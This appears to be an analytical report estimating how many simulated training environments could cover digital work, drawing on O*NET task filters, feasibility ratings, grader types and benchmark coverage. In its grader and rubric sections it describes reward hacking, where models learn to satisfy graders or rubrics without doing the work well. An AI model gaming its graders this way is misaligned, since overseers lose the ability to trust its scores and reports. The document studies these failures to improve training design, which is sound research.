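Dingel and Neiman used O*NET's surveys of working conditions and general work activities to choose 15 criteria, any one of which would rule out working from home in an occupation. Seven are about working conditions, for example that most respondents work outdoors every day, or that the average respondent uses email less than once a month. The other eight are about activities that respondents rate as very important, such as handling objects, operating vehicles or working directly with the public.

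Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound because it counts an occupation as possible from home if it meets none of the 15 conditions, even if doing the work at home would be difficult. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day. But a May 2020 survey that Dingel and Neiman cite makes the figure look more realistic, since 35% of US respondents were working entirely from home.

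The estimate also depends on the data and assumptions. The same classification gives 41% for the United States with employment data from the International Labour Organization instead of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It treats 98% of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home, which made sense when schools had closed. Classifying them as unable to work from home would lower the estimate from 37% to about 31%.

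Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, trained a language model to read nearly 600 million job postings from five English-speaking countries and counted those that let new employees work remotely at least one day a week. This measures what employers offer, which may be less than what is technically possible. The count also includes jobs that are only partly remote.

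Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* uses the home-work estimate to project how much the economy would grow if AI could do all remote work. The results range from a doubling to more than a tenfold increase.

The 37% has two problems as a value for d. It applies to whole occupations, so it leaves out the computer work of nurses and lab technicians. It also measures whether a job can be done from home, which is different from whether it is done on a computer. Dingel and Neiman scored the occupations by hand as a check, and the two methods disagreed completely on some of them. The survey rule counts childcare workers and couriers as able to work from home, and travel agents and telephone operators as unable to. The hand scores are the reverse in all four cases. For simulated software the hand scores are clearly better, since a travel agent works mostly through a booking system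 and a childcare worker doesn't.

### Three filters of the same list

Three recent papers classified O*NET's individual task statements instead of whole occupations. They started from almost the same list but reached very different estimates of how much work is done on computers.

| | Shao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (2026) | Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Is it a computer job, and can the worker finish this task on a computer? | Does the task involve computer use? | Does the task need a physical body? |
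| Statements left | 2,131 | 5,806 | 10,045 |
| Share of the list | 11% | 31% | 56% |
| Occupations left | 287 | 743 | 847 |
| Statements per occupation left | 7.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) gives the smallest count, which Wang and colleagues reused in their 2025 comparison of human and AI workflows. Shao and colleagues first gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the title of each occupation and asked, "Does this job mainly involve using computers?" They then asked whether a worker could finish each task on a computer. They also dropped tasks that had no core or supplemental label and tasks that workers do less than about once a month.

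The question about the job title removes an occupation's paperwork along with its physical work. If GPT-4o classifies nursing as not mainly computer work, every statement about patient records is removed too. The other criteria remove many statements from the 287 occupations that pass. At the usual 20 or so each, these occupations would have about 5,800 statements, but only 2,131 are left.

Shao and colleagues wanted to ask workers which tasks they would like AI agents to take over, so it made sense to focus on regular tasks in computer-based jobs. The frequency rule is a mistake for counting environments, though, because it excludes tasks an agent would still need to practise, such as the tax returns that the payroll clerk in the earlier example files four times a year.

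The count of 5,806 from Wang and colleagues (2026) is 2.7 times as large, almost entirely because it includes 2.6 times as many occupations. This suggests that the smaller count is lower largely because of its question about job titles. The 2026 paper doesn't define "involve computer use." It includes a prompt for labeling each task as digital or physical with a model, but describes that as a separate step, so it isn't clear exactly what the 5,806 statements have in common.

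Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink set the loosest test. A statement passes if a worker or an AI system could do the task primarily through digital means, and fails if it "irreducibly requires physical embodiment." They told the models to consider methods that are available now or plausible within five years. The job as a whole doesn't have to involve computers, and rare tasks count. Of the 894 occupations, 847 have at least some digital work, and the 47 with none include dishwashers and stonemasons.

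Compared with the 5,806, most of the additional statements come from occupations that both filters include. Many are probably conversations. A client meeting doesn't irreducibly require a body, even if people usually hold it in person, but a stricter reader could say it isn't primarily digital either. The pass and fail conditions don't settle such cases, and the models seem to have tended to pass them. Mental health counsellors and family therapists score above the median occupation for how feasible it would be to train AI on their work, which would be surprising if the models had failed most of their contact with clients.

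The choice of question changes the number of statements that pass almost fivefold, which is a much larger effect than the choice of model has. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the test with three models, each pair of models agreed on 93.6% to 95.3% of statements, and the share that failed ranged only from 42.8% to 43.9%.

How much the choice of filter changes an estimate of environments depends on the unit. If U is the number of task statements, the three filters leave between 2,131 and 10,045 of them. If U is the number of occupations, they leave between 287 and 847, a threefold range. The upper count of occupations is less useful because a single digital task statement keeps an occupation on the list. A floor-cleaning job with one record-keeping task would count as much as accounting, though it has little need for its own simulated workplace.

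### Differences between groups of occupations

Computer work is unevenly distributed across occupations. In the survey-based classification, all computing and mathematical jobs could be done from home, as could 88% of jobs in business and finance and 65% in office and administrative support. The share is 28% for sales, 5% for healthcare practitioners and zero for construction.

Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the digital share of the work in each group from their labels for individual tasks, weighted by employment. For three of the groups, a comparison with the work-from-home figures shows how much the definition matters:

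| Group | Jobs possible from home, survey rule | Jobs possible from home, scored by hand | Digital share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Legal | 97% | 84% | 70% |
| Architecture and engineering | 61% | 88% | 71% |

The figures for management agree closely. For legal work, almost all jobs could be done from home under the survey rule, but the model labelled 30% of the work as physical. Some of this may be court appearances and client meetings, which can be held by video call but are not computer work in the ordinary sense. For engineering, the survey rule gives the lower figure. It excludes an entire occupation if, for example, inspecting equipment is very important to it, even if its members spend most of the day on calculations and drawings.

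Managers receive 14.9% of US pay. If 88% of their tasks are digital, software environments could cover management work that accounts for about 13% of all US pay. This assumes that digital tasks take up the same share of managers' time as of their task lists, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that builders can simulate digital work.

### Digital work and work that software can simulate

People do some tasks entirely on a computer, such as calculating deductions from a time sheet. Other tasks happen elsewhere, and the computer only holds a record of them. Shao and colleagues kept a statement about emergency dispatchers maintaining files of information relating to emergency calls. A dispatcher can do all of this in a records program, so a simulated copy of the program would be enough to train an agent. The call also leaves an entry in the program, but an agent trained only on these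 entries wouldn't learn how to get an address from a panicking caller.

A classifier that sees only a short task description can easily confuse fully digital tasks with partly digital ones. "Direct the tracking of defects," a task of quality control managers, is digital if the defects are already in a database, but only partly digital if the manager also has to decide whether the inspectors on the factory floor are missing something.

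Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also had their models score each statement that passed the physical test on how cheaply and faithfully software could reproduce the task's setting. This was one of eight ratings of suitability for training. A score of 10 means the setting is already digital and trivial to copy, and a score of 1 means the task needs live markets or real people with something at stake. The average was 5.6. Another rating measured how easily an agent could do the task through programming interfaces and command lines. The correlation between the two was only 0.26, so work that is easy to do through software is often hard to simulate.

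These scores suggest that 56% is an upper limit for d. If a builder accepted only statements that scored at least 5, between 28% and 42% of the full list would remain. A threshold of 8 would leave between 14% and 28%. These ranges follow from the published quartiles, but they are less reliable than the physical test because a model's choice between a 4 and a 5 is fairly arbitrary.

Air traffic controllers, nuclear reactor operators and power plant operators all rank above the median for training feasibility, though few people would call their jobs computer work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink attribute these rankings partly to immediate feedback from instrumented systems. An operator in a control room already sees the plant through gauges and screens, so a program that models the plant can produce the same readings. Much of a chief executive's output is digital, but the paper puts chief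 executives among the occupations whose settings are hard to simulate.

The sound of a phone call is easy to reproduce, but the person on the other end isn't. A language model can play the caller, which may be good enough for changing a hotel booking. Travel agents rank sixth out of 894 occupations for training feasibility, although Dingel and Neiman's survey rule classifies their job as one that can't be done from home. But a simulated caller has nothing at stake, so an agent that learned to negotiate debt repayments with one might learn what persuades the model, which could differ from what persuades someone about to lose their home.

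A builder could run a meeting as a chat or a voice call, with models as the other participants. It is harder to supply what the participants already know about each other. A manager who asks a colleague to give up part of a budget relies on past favours and a sense of what the colleague will accept. None of this is in the company's files, so the builder would have to invent it, and the agent would learn to handle the invented version. The 88% for management is therefore better read as the share of work done on computers, and the share a builder can simulate is probably lower.

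**Decisions that depend on a physical site.** A construction manager might decide from an office whether to pour concrete after heavy rain. A classifier could reasonably call this task digital because the decision is recorded as a message or schedule entry, but the manager may base it on having walked around the site that morning. An environment could supply photographs and moisture readings instead, but its builder would already have chosen which facts matter, and noticing those facts is part of the manager's job.

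## Learnability ratings: which tasks have outcomes that can be checked automatically

The formula for the number of environments first removes physical work, through d, and then multiplies by c, the share of the remaining work whose results a grader can score. A payroll clerk's letter about holiday pay and a chief executive's letter to shareholders are both computer work, and one simulated office could host both. A program can check the holiday pay figure, but experienced directors might disagree about whether the shareholder letter is good. The value of c therefore depends on both the work and which graders a developer accepts.

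### Kinds of grader

Most graders belong to one of five types, and a simulated payroll office could use all of them:

| Grader | How it scores an attempt | Payroll example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | compares the answer with a stored one | Is each employee's net pay right to the cent? | rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | run the agent's code on inputs with known results | Does the agent's overtime formula work on 20 sample time sheets? | miss errors on inputs that nobody tested |
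| Check of system state | reads the files or database afterwards | Does the payroll system hold one correct payment per employee? | misses damage outside the fields it reads |
| Rubric scored by a model | a language model marks each written criterion | Does a letter about an overpayment state the amount, the cause and the ways to repay? | the model can misjudge, and the rubric can leave out what matters |
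| Expert judgement | an experienced person rates the work | Was it sensible to recover the money all at once? | slow, and experts disagree |

The first three need only a program, so they cost almost nothing per attempt and always give the same attempt the same score. Expert judgement is far too slow to score every attempt in training. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), at MIT, collected more than 17,000 evaluations by workers on over 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET, about six per task. Scoring eight attempts at each of 3,000 tasks would take 24,000 judgements for one pass, and training usually takes many passes. Experts are more useful for writing answer keys and rubrics and for checking a sample of the scores.

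Even a simple grading program can reward the wrong behavior. *In open RLVR, improvement depends on the instrument*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, rewarded a model only for putting its answers in the right format. The format score rose from 0.438 to 1.000, but accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. The experiment also compared three ways of finding the final answer in the model's text. Taking the last number was the most faithful method, but training with it produced the lowest accuracy, 0.320 compared with 0.460 and 0.480 for the other two. A grader that measures a finished model well can therefore be a poor choice for training.

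Sellers often combine graders. *Support RL Tasks & Verifiers*, a listing from the data company Appen, offers 500 customer-support tasks graded by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one, with optional rubric scoring. Stored answers work well for some of the tasks, such as approving or denying a refund under a written policy. They work less well for keeping customers from leaving, because whether a customer stays becomes clear only weeks later. For those tasks, a stored answer can only show whether the agent did what the task's author thought would work.

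### The RL Feasibility Index

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink combine their ratings of O*NET's task statements into the RL Feasibility Index. The main rater in the revised version of their paper is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the 17,893 statements with valid scores, 43.9% fail the physical test and get an index of zero.

The model then gives each of the other 10,045 statements eight ratings from 1 to 10, writing a short justification before each number. The prompt instructs the model to assume that the agent starts as a capable language model and only needs further training. The prompt also defines a subjective task as feasible if someone can break it down into criteria that a grader can check, so the ratings rest on the assumption that rubrics work.

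The index is the average of the eight ratings, rescaled so that all ones give 0 and all tens give 100:

Index = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

The last two columns below use invented ratings to show how the score for "Draft written correspondence" could differ between a legal secretary and a chief executive:

| Rating | What a 10 means | Average, all digital tasks | Legal secretary | Chief executive |
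|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | a program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 | 7 | 3 |
| Simulability | the setting is already digital and trivial to copy | 5.6 | 9 | 4 |
| Observability | all the relevant information is in digital form | 5.8 | 8 | 3 |
| Variability | every instance has the same structure | 4.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Decision depth | the task takes a single step | 5.4 | 8 | 4 |
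| Feedback | the agent gets a signal at every step | 5.9 | 7 | 3 |
| Tool access | the agent can work entirely through text or code | 6.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Output | the task leaves a self-contained product to inspect | 6.6 | 9 | 8 |

The secretary's ratings add up to 63, so the average is 7.875 and the index is (7.875 − 1) / 9 × 100, or 76. The chief executive's add up to 36, for an average of 4.5 and an index of 39. The published averages in the third column give an index of 52, the same as the paper's mean for tasks that pass the physical test.

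Variability and verification have the lowest average ratings but affect the number of environments differently. A task drops out of c if nobody can verify its result. A developer can still train on a task that varies a lot, but needs more training tasks and perhaps more variants of the setting, which the formula counts in m.

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance. The weights make almost no difference, since weighted and unweighted scores correlate at 0.9995. The average occupation scores 29. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks are near the top. They scored 71, 69 and 66 in the paper's first version, which used an older rater. The 47 occupations with no digital tasks score zero. Among occupations whose work is almost entirely digital, physicists, editors and writers score relatively low.

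### Why an average can mislead

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight the eight ratings equally, arguing that a task with perfect verification but no way to simulate it is no better for training than one with a perfect simulation but no way to verify it. This is true, but it is a reason not to average the ratings, because training fails in both cases. A task that scored 1 for verification and 8 for everything else would get an index of 68, well above the average of 52, even though experts couldn't agree on what a good result looked like. Taking the lowest rating, or multiplying the ratings together, would avoid this.

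The verification rating is more useful than the index for estimating c. A quarter of the digital tasks score 3 or less on it, the median is 5, and a quarter score 7 or more. If a developer required a score of at least 7, c would be between 25% and 50%. The range is wide because the published quartiles don't show how many tasks share the same score. Choosing the threshold also takes judgement, because the rubric defines a 10 as a fully deterministic check, but a 7 could mean a reliable program that covers most of the task or a good rubric that covers all of it.

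Multiplying this c by a d that already excludes tasks with poor simulations would remove many tasks twice, because the eight ratings mostly rise and fall together. A single common factor explains 69% of their variation. A builder who requires both a good simulation and a good grader would therefore keep more tasks than the product of the two shares suggests.

### How far raters agree

The revised paper repeats the exercise with two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the open-weight GLM-5.3. Occupation scores from any two of the three models correlate at about 0.97, and task scores at 0.87 to 0.90.

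These correlations overstate how well the models agree on the eight ratings, because they include all the tasks that got a zero for being physical. The gap between zero and the average of 52 for tasks that passed the physical test accounts for about 80% of the variance in task scores. Two models that agreed on which tasks are physical but gave unrelated scores to the rest would therefore still have a correlation of about 0.80. The actual correlations are higher, even though the models disagree about the physical test for about 5% of tasks, so the models do agree to some extent on the eight ratings.

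The index also agrees much less with ratings of exposure to AI among tasks that pass the physical test than across all occupations. The best-known measure of exposure, from a team led by OpenAI researchers, is whether a language model of early 2023 could cut the time for a task by at least half without lowering quality, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026). Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. Across all occupations, the index correlates at 0.85 with the human ratings and 0.91 with GPT-4's. Among tasks that pass the physical test, the correlations are −0.10 and 0.38.

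A model can save a physicist or an editor a lot of time on work that no grader can score, so a correlation near zero doesn't show that the index is wrong. But the difference between −0.10 and 0.38 is a concern, because the exposure question was the same and only the rater changed. Human raters gave medical transcriptionists an exposure score of 0.23, for example, and GPT-4 gave them 0.87. Some of the agreement between the index and GPT-4's ratings may therefore come from habits that language models share. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that such biases are possible and that the comparison doesn't establish agreement on digital work.

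Ratings by different models can also diverge widely. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) compares three models' ratings of the same tasks under the dominant exposure rubric and finds agreement as low as 57%. Northwestern University's article about the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, reports that the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51%. These results aren't directly comparable with the correlations of 0.97, because Yin and colleagues used a different rubric and measured how often the models gave identical labels. They do show that ratings can depend heavily on the rater's judgment even when the rubric looks precise.

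*Nine Raters, One Index* compared nine models and found that the share of British jobs with an exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The study therefore uses the scores only to rank jobs. The RL Feasibility Index may also be most reliable as a ranking, since GLM-5.3 gave digital tasks an average of 60 and the other two models gave them 52. A ranking is enough to choose which environments to build first, but estimating c requires an absolute level, where raters differ most.

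More raters wouldn't settle whether tasks with high scores are easier to learn. Nobody seems to have tested this by building environments for a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring tasks, training a model in both and comparing the improvement. The first version of the paper looked at job adverts instead. After ChatGPT's release, occupations one standard deviation higher on the index had 2.9% fewer openings than would otherwise be expected (p = 0.085). This evidence is weak, and hiring depends on costs and the speed of adoption as well as on what a model can learn. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* makes a similar point about exposure scores in general, which researchers can't yet check against outcomes. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that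 the scores should be based on evidence from the start.

### Training on work without a single right answer

Results from training with rubrics are more informative about c than the ratings, because they show whether tasks in the middle of the verification scale are usable. *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, its best version had a relative gain of up to 31% over a common alternative in which a model gives each answer one overall score. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench is also graded with rubrics, while GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the larger gain came on the test that was more like the training. The model may have become better at medicine, better at satisfying rubrics, or both.

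The startup Paper Instruments has applied rubrics to a broader range of office work, training an open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, on synthetic assignments in finance, law, consulting and operations. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports that the trained model improved on all six knowledge-work benchmarks the company tried, by 4.1 points on average. On the company's internal test suite, the model also beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5. These are the company's own results, and it chose the benchmarks and wrote the internal suite.

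The report is also useful for its account of how rubrics fail. One assignment asks for a board update on a company's sales forecast. A complete answer separates what the board can approve now, including version 7 of the forecast, from the wording and tables that lawyers still have to clear. The company tested three possible criteria on six sample answers, three complete and three incomplete:

- A criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects two of the complete answers.
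- A criterion that asks for "a useful forecast update for the board" accepts all six.
- A criterion that spells out which decisions the board can make now and which must wait accepts only the three complete answers.

A vague criterion does more harm in training than in an exam, where it would only make the marks a little generous. The agent tries the task many times and the algorithm reinforces whatever earns credit, so the agent can learn to write updates that sound useful but leave out the lawyers. Good criteria have to contain the facts of the particular case, so each training task needs its own rubric.

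Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how models exploit such graders to get high scores without doing the work well, which is called reward hacking. They trained models against one grader, then had a panel of three stronger models from different developers judge the results. Their metrics cover cases where the training grader gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and cases where the answer meets the criteria but the rubric leaves out something important. Stronger graders reduced reward hacking but didn't guarantee that a higher rubric score meant better work overall. This makes sense, because a stronger grader can apply a rubric more accurately but can't add what its author left out.

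Rubric training so far supports a higher value of c for work that ends in a document. Half of the digital tasks in the RL Feasibility Index score at least 8 for leaving a concrete output. If a rubric can grade any such output, c is between 50% and 75%, compared with 25% to 50% under the stricter verification threshold. Since 56% of O*NET's task statements pass the physical test, the higher range covers 28% to 42% of the full list and the lower range covers 14% to 28%. The higher range is closer to a ceiling because it includes letters like the chief executive's, whose quality is hard to judge even though they are easy to inspect.

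Weighting by pay would probably lower these shares. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that workers in occupations with above-median exposure to AI and below-median feasibility for training earn $122,970 on average, compared with $93,783 across all positions. Almost half of these workers are chief executives. Much of the work that is hardest to grade is therefore in jobs that receive a large share of the wage bill.

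### Where checkable work could produce its own data

Companies can also collect training data from ordinary work instead of building it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which doing a task produces data, and the data makes AI better at the task. Output of task i is

y_i = ψ^L · l + ψ_i^K(A_i(D)) · k

Here l is labour and ψ^L its productivity, k is capital (mainly computing power for AI) and ψ_i^K its productivity in task i. A_i(D) is the amount of data useful for task i, which can include data from other tasks. Firms switch a task from workers to AI when AI becomes cheaper. The switch produces more data, which makes AI even more productive.

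Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink connect this model to verifiability, which affects whether a task yields useful training data. A record of someone's work shows what they did, but reinforcement learning also needs a score for how well they did it. A payroll system can supply both, because a later correction shows that the original payment was wrong. A record of a merger negotiation doesn't show whether a different offer would have done better.

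Paper Instruments considered training on records of real users but decided against it, because users leave assumptions unstated. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue. A grader built on that assumption would penalise a good answer that ranks the companies by market value. The company would also have had to recreate the user's software and data exactly so that the agent could repeat the task. Even work that leaves detailed records may therefore need someone to build an environment for it.

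In the model, whether AI eventually takes over tasks with little data depends on σ, which measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another, and η, which measures how much extra data raises AI's productivity. If tasks share no data, AI eventually does everything when σ ≤ 1/η. For an η of 0.5, that means a σ of 2 or less. When tasks are this hard to replace, the economy has to keep producing the ones with little data, so their data grows too. When σ is above the threshold, capital can keep flowing to the tasks with plenty of data, and workers keep the rest.

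Sharing data changes this result. If every task can benefit from every other task's data through some chain of related tasks, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η. It can still take a very long time, because the share of tasks left to workers shrinks as a power of time. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, going from 10% to 5% might take ten years, and going from 5% to 2.5% would take another twenty. A well-connected core of tasks with plenty of data can also be automated much faster than the rest of the economy while little of its data reaches the other tasks. If checkable work forms that core, purpose-built environments would matter most for the work outside it, where graders are hardest to write.

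Farboodi and colleagues assume the links between tasks and derive the consequences, so their model can't be used to estimate how strong the links are. The value of r in the formula for the number of environments is also uncertain, because r and the strength of the links both depend on how much an agent that learns one kind of work improves at another.

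## Benchmark mapping: how much of the inventory a set of test tasks reaches

The transfer term r in the formula is the number of units of work that one environment covers. Researchers can roughly estimate an upper limit on r without training a model, by listing the O*NET entries that a set of tasks involves. So far they have mostly done this with benchmarks, which test agents instead of training them, but benchmark tasks have the same parts as training tasks. The share of O*NET covered depends heavily on the level of detail. The 220 public test tasks in *GDPval* reach 58.5% of O*NET's general work activities by one count, but only about 1% of its task statements.

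### Mapping 43 benchmarks

In their 2026 study comparing benchmark effort with pay, Wang and colleagues collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They arranged O*NET's descriptions of work in two trees. The domain tree has 23 job families (O*NET's 22 major groups and, presumably, the military), which divide into 743 occupations and then 5,806 task statements that involve computer use. The skill tree has four headings, such as "Interacting with Others," which divide into nine subheadings and then the 41 general work activities.

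OpenAI's GPT-5 received each test task's instruction along with the trees and listed every relevant path from the top of a tree to the bottom. For example, a task about matching invoices to payments might get one path through office and administrative support to bookkeeping clerks, and another that ends in "Processing Information." Coverage of a tree is the share of its paths that at least one task reaches.

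The model mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. Many benchmarks consist largely of similar tasks, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little coverage.

GPT-5 returned a valid domain path for 91.2% of these tasks and a valid skill path for 95.5%. The paper gives two different accounts of how people then checked a sample. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks and agreed with the model on 90.9% of domains and 89.3% of skills. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed on 92% of domains and 93% of skills.

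An error rate of about 10% has little effect on estimates of where most tasks fall, but it matters more for coverage. One wrong match is enough to mark a category as reached, while a missed match changes nothing if another task reaches the same category. Over thousands of tasks, errors therefore tend to inflate measured coverage, especially for categories that few tasks really involve.

### Variety and volume

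Together, the 43 benchmarks reach 56.5% of the domain tree and 85.4% of the skill tree. The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much it reaches:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Domains | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | professional assignments | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| TheAgentCompany | jobs in a simulated software company | 175 | 30.4% | 56.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | freelance projects | 9 | 21.7% | 17.1% |
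| ColBench | mostly programming | 20,020 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| WorkArena | office tasks on a web platform | 16,833 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| WebShop | online shopping | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |

Nine freelance projects reach almost as much as WorkArena's 16,833 tasks. WorkArena's figures come from a sample of 300 tasks, but a larger sample would probably not change them much. To check their sampling, Wang and colleagues shuffled each benchmark's tasks 500 times and recorded when their stopping rule took effect. On average, it took effect after about 100 of 300 tasks for WorkArena, 14 of 300 for WebShop, and 8 of 300 for a travel-planning benchmark. The rule never took effect within GDPval's 220 tasks.

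A developer who wants to reach many kinds of work should therefore add different kinds of task before adding more of the same kind. More tasks of the same kind may still help with training, since a model needs repeated practice, but they don't increase coverage.

### What the percentages count

Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the denominator for domains should be the number of paths in the tree, which is 5,806 if each path ends in a task statement. The published figures don't fit that total, because the Remote Labor Index's nine projects would have to involve about 1,260 statements, or 140 each, to reach the reported 21.7%.

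All 44 published domain figures (one for each benchmark and one for the total) are multiples of 1/23, after rounding. For example, 47.8% is 11/23 and 56.5% is 13/23. Only 23 of the thousand possible percentages from 0.1 to 100.0 are such multiples, so this can't be a coincidence. For skills, 41 of the 44 figures are multiples of 1/41. The other three, 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, are multiples of 1/9, and the skill tree has nine subheadings. Coverage therefore seems to be the share of the 23 job families or 41 general work activities reached, and three skill figures seem to have been computed one level higher by mistake.

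The appendix doesn't give the denominators, and its coverage figures are very different from those in the main results. The travel-planning benchmark, for example, has 8.7% domain coverage in the main results and 95.4% in the appendix. The appendix uses Chao1, which estimates how many categories a sample missed, based on how many appeared in it only once or twice. Its 95.4% means that the sample included nearly all of the few kinds of work in that benchmark.

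The sampling test suggests that Wang and colleagues also had finer counts. The 220 tasks in *GDPval* make 44 batches of five. If the stopping rule had tracked only the 11 job families and 24 general activities that the benchmark reaches, at least nine batches would have added nothing, and the rule would probably have ended sampling early. It did not, so it probably tracked more detailed paths.

Together, 43 benchmarks contain at least one task from 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 general activities. *GDPval* alone reaches 11 of those families and 24 of those activities, so the other 42 benchmarks add two families and 11 activities. Every family counts equally once a task reaches it, so legal work, with 0.3% of the examples, counts as much as computing.

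*GDPval* includes its own count, based on labels from the professionals who wrote its tasks. It gives 26 general activities, close to GPT-5's 24, which is a point in favour of mapping by language model at this level. Coverage is much lower at finer levels:

| Level | Reached by the 220 tasks | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job family | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| General work activity | 24 to 26 | 41 | 59% to 63% |
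| Occupation | 44 | 831 | 5% |
| Task statement, chosen occupations only | 208 | 1,470 | 14% |
| Task statement, all of O*NET | 208 | 18,838 | 1% |

*GDPval* gives 1,470 as O*NET's total, but that is presumably the number of statements for the 44 occupations in the benchmark. Coverage falls by a similar amount in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which counts intermediate activities for each occupation. Its 114 test items for economists cover 2 of the 10 relevant activities, and its 117 items for purchasing coordinators cover 1 of 10.

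### How benchmark builders choose the work

For *GDPval*, OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it chose about five occupations with the largest wage bills among those it classified as mostly digital. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by O*NET's ratings, as digital. OpenAI left out the "all other" occupations, some of which have very large wage bills. Experienced professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work.

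Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of all US pay. That figure counts all of their pay, but the public tasks involve about 14% of the occupations' task statements. The full set is larger, with 1,320 tasks and at least 30 per occupation.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, extends the list with GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI. These tasks add 36 occupations, for a total of 80. This broadens coverage with only about two tasks per added occupation, but the gain doesn't track the occupations' share of total wages, since GDPWorks isn't a GDP-weighted sample.

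*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, went in the opposite direction. A small team of annotators wrote about 90% of its 108 tasks, learning each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself, and drawing ideas from online discussions and their own jobs. The team sorted the finished tasks into seven domains and 21 subcategories, then matched them to occupational groups to estimate their economic value from wage bills. Document preparation has the largest share of that value at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%. These shares seem to describe how the value divides among the tasks the team wrote, so a developer can't use them to determine how much of the economy the tasks leave out.

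Its design is more useful for estimating how many tasks can share a setting. The 108 tasks run on ordinary desktop programs and 31 simulated web services, including email, banking and team chat. Most tasks use two or more of these, so a builder who has already simulated an inbox and a bank can reuse them for both an expense claim task and a visa application task.

Wang and colleagues, who compared human and AI workflows in 2025, make the strongest claim for a small number of tasks. They claim that 16 tasks covering five skills represent 71.9% of the daily work in 287 occupations. The remaining work includes communication and decision-making, which they left out because they were studying agents working alone. If the 71.9% is a share of the study's 2,131 computer-based task statements, the 16 tasks represent about 8% of all O*NET task statements.

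Two tasks represent each of the less structured skills. For writing, these are a quarterly financial report and a job description for new graduates. Wang and colleagues also classify drafting judicial opinions as writing, so their method would count these two tasks as representing that work. They report that the tasks for each skill cover between 70.1% and 95.2% of the employment that uses it, but they apparently count an occupation in full once the tasks match some of its work. They acknowledge that the study doesn't capture the full diversity of real working contexts.

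All 16 tasks run in TheAgentCompany's sandbox, and 14 of them come from that benchmark. If each simulated setting counts as one environment, a single environment "covers" 71.9% of computer-based work.

### The fewest environments that touch everything

Finding the fewest environments that together touch every work category on a list is known as the set-cover problem. The exact answer is hard to compute for a long list, but a simple method often comes close. The developer first chooses the environment that touches the most categories, then repeatedly adds the one that touches the most categories not yet reached.

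The six environments below are invented. Each column is a broad category, the word before each colon is a narrower category, and each full cell is a specific kind of work.

| Environment | Working with data | Producing documents | Dealing with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll office | Calculate: net pay | Update: employee records | Answer: questions on payslips |
| Law firm | Check: citations | Draft: contracts | Negotiate: settlements |
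| Marketing agency | Analyse: campaign results | Design: slides | Schedule: client meetings |
| Travel agency | Calculate: fares | Update: bookings | Schedule: airport transfers |
| Insurer | Check: claims | Draft: decision letters | Answer: questions on cover |
| Estate agency | Analyse: local prices | Design: brochures | Negotiate: sale prices |

Any single environment touches all three broad categories. Each one touches only three of the nine narrower categories, so touching all nine takes at least three environments, and the first three are enough. At the finest level there are 18 kinds of work, each found in only one environment, so the developer needs all six environments.

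More generally, if no environment touches more than k of the U categories, the developer needs at least U/k environments. The payroll office discussed earlier gives realistic values for k:

| Level | Categories in O*NET (U) | Touched by one payroll office (k) | Minimum number of environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| General activity | 41 | 14 | 3 |
| Intermediate activity | 332 | 17 at most | 20 |
| Detailed activity | 2,087 | 17 | 123 |
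| Task statement | 18,838 | about 17 | 1,109 |

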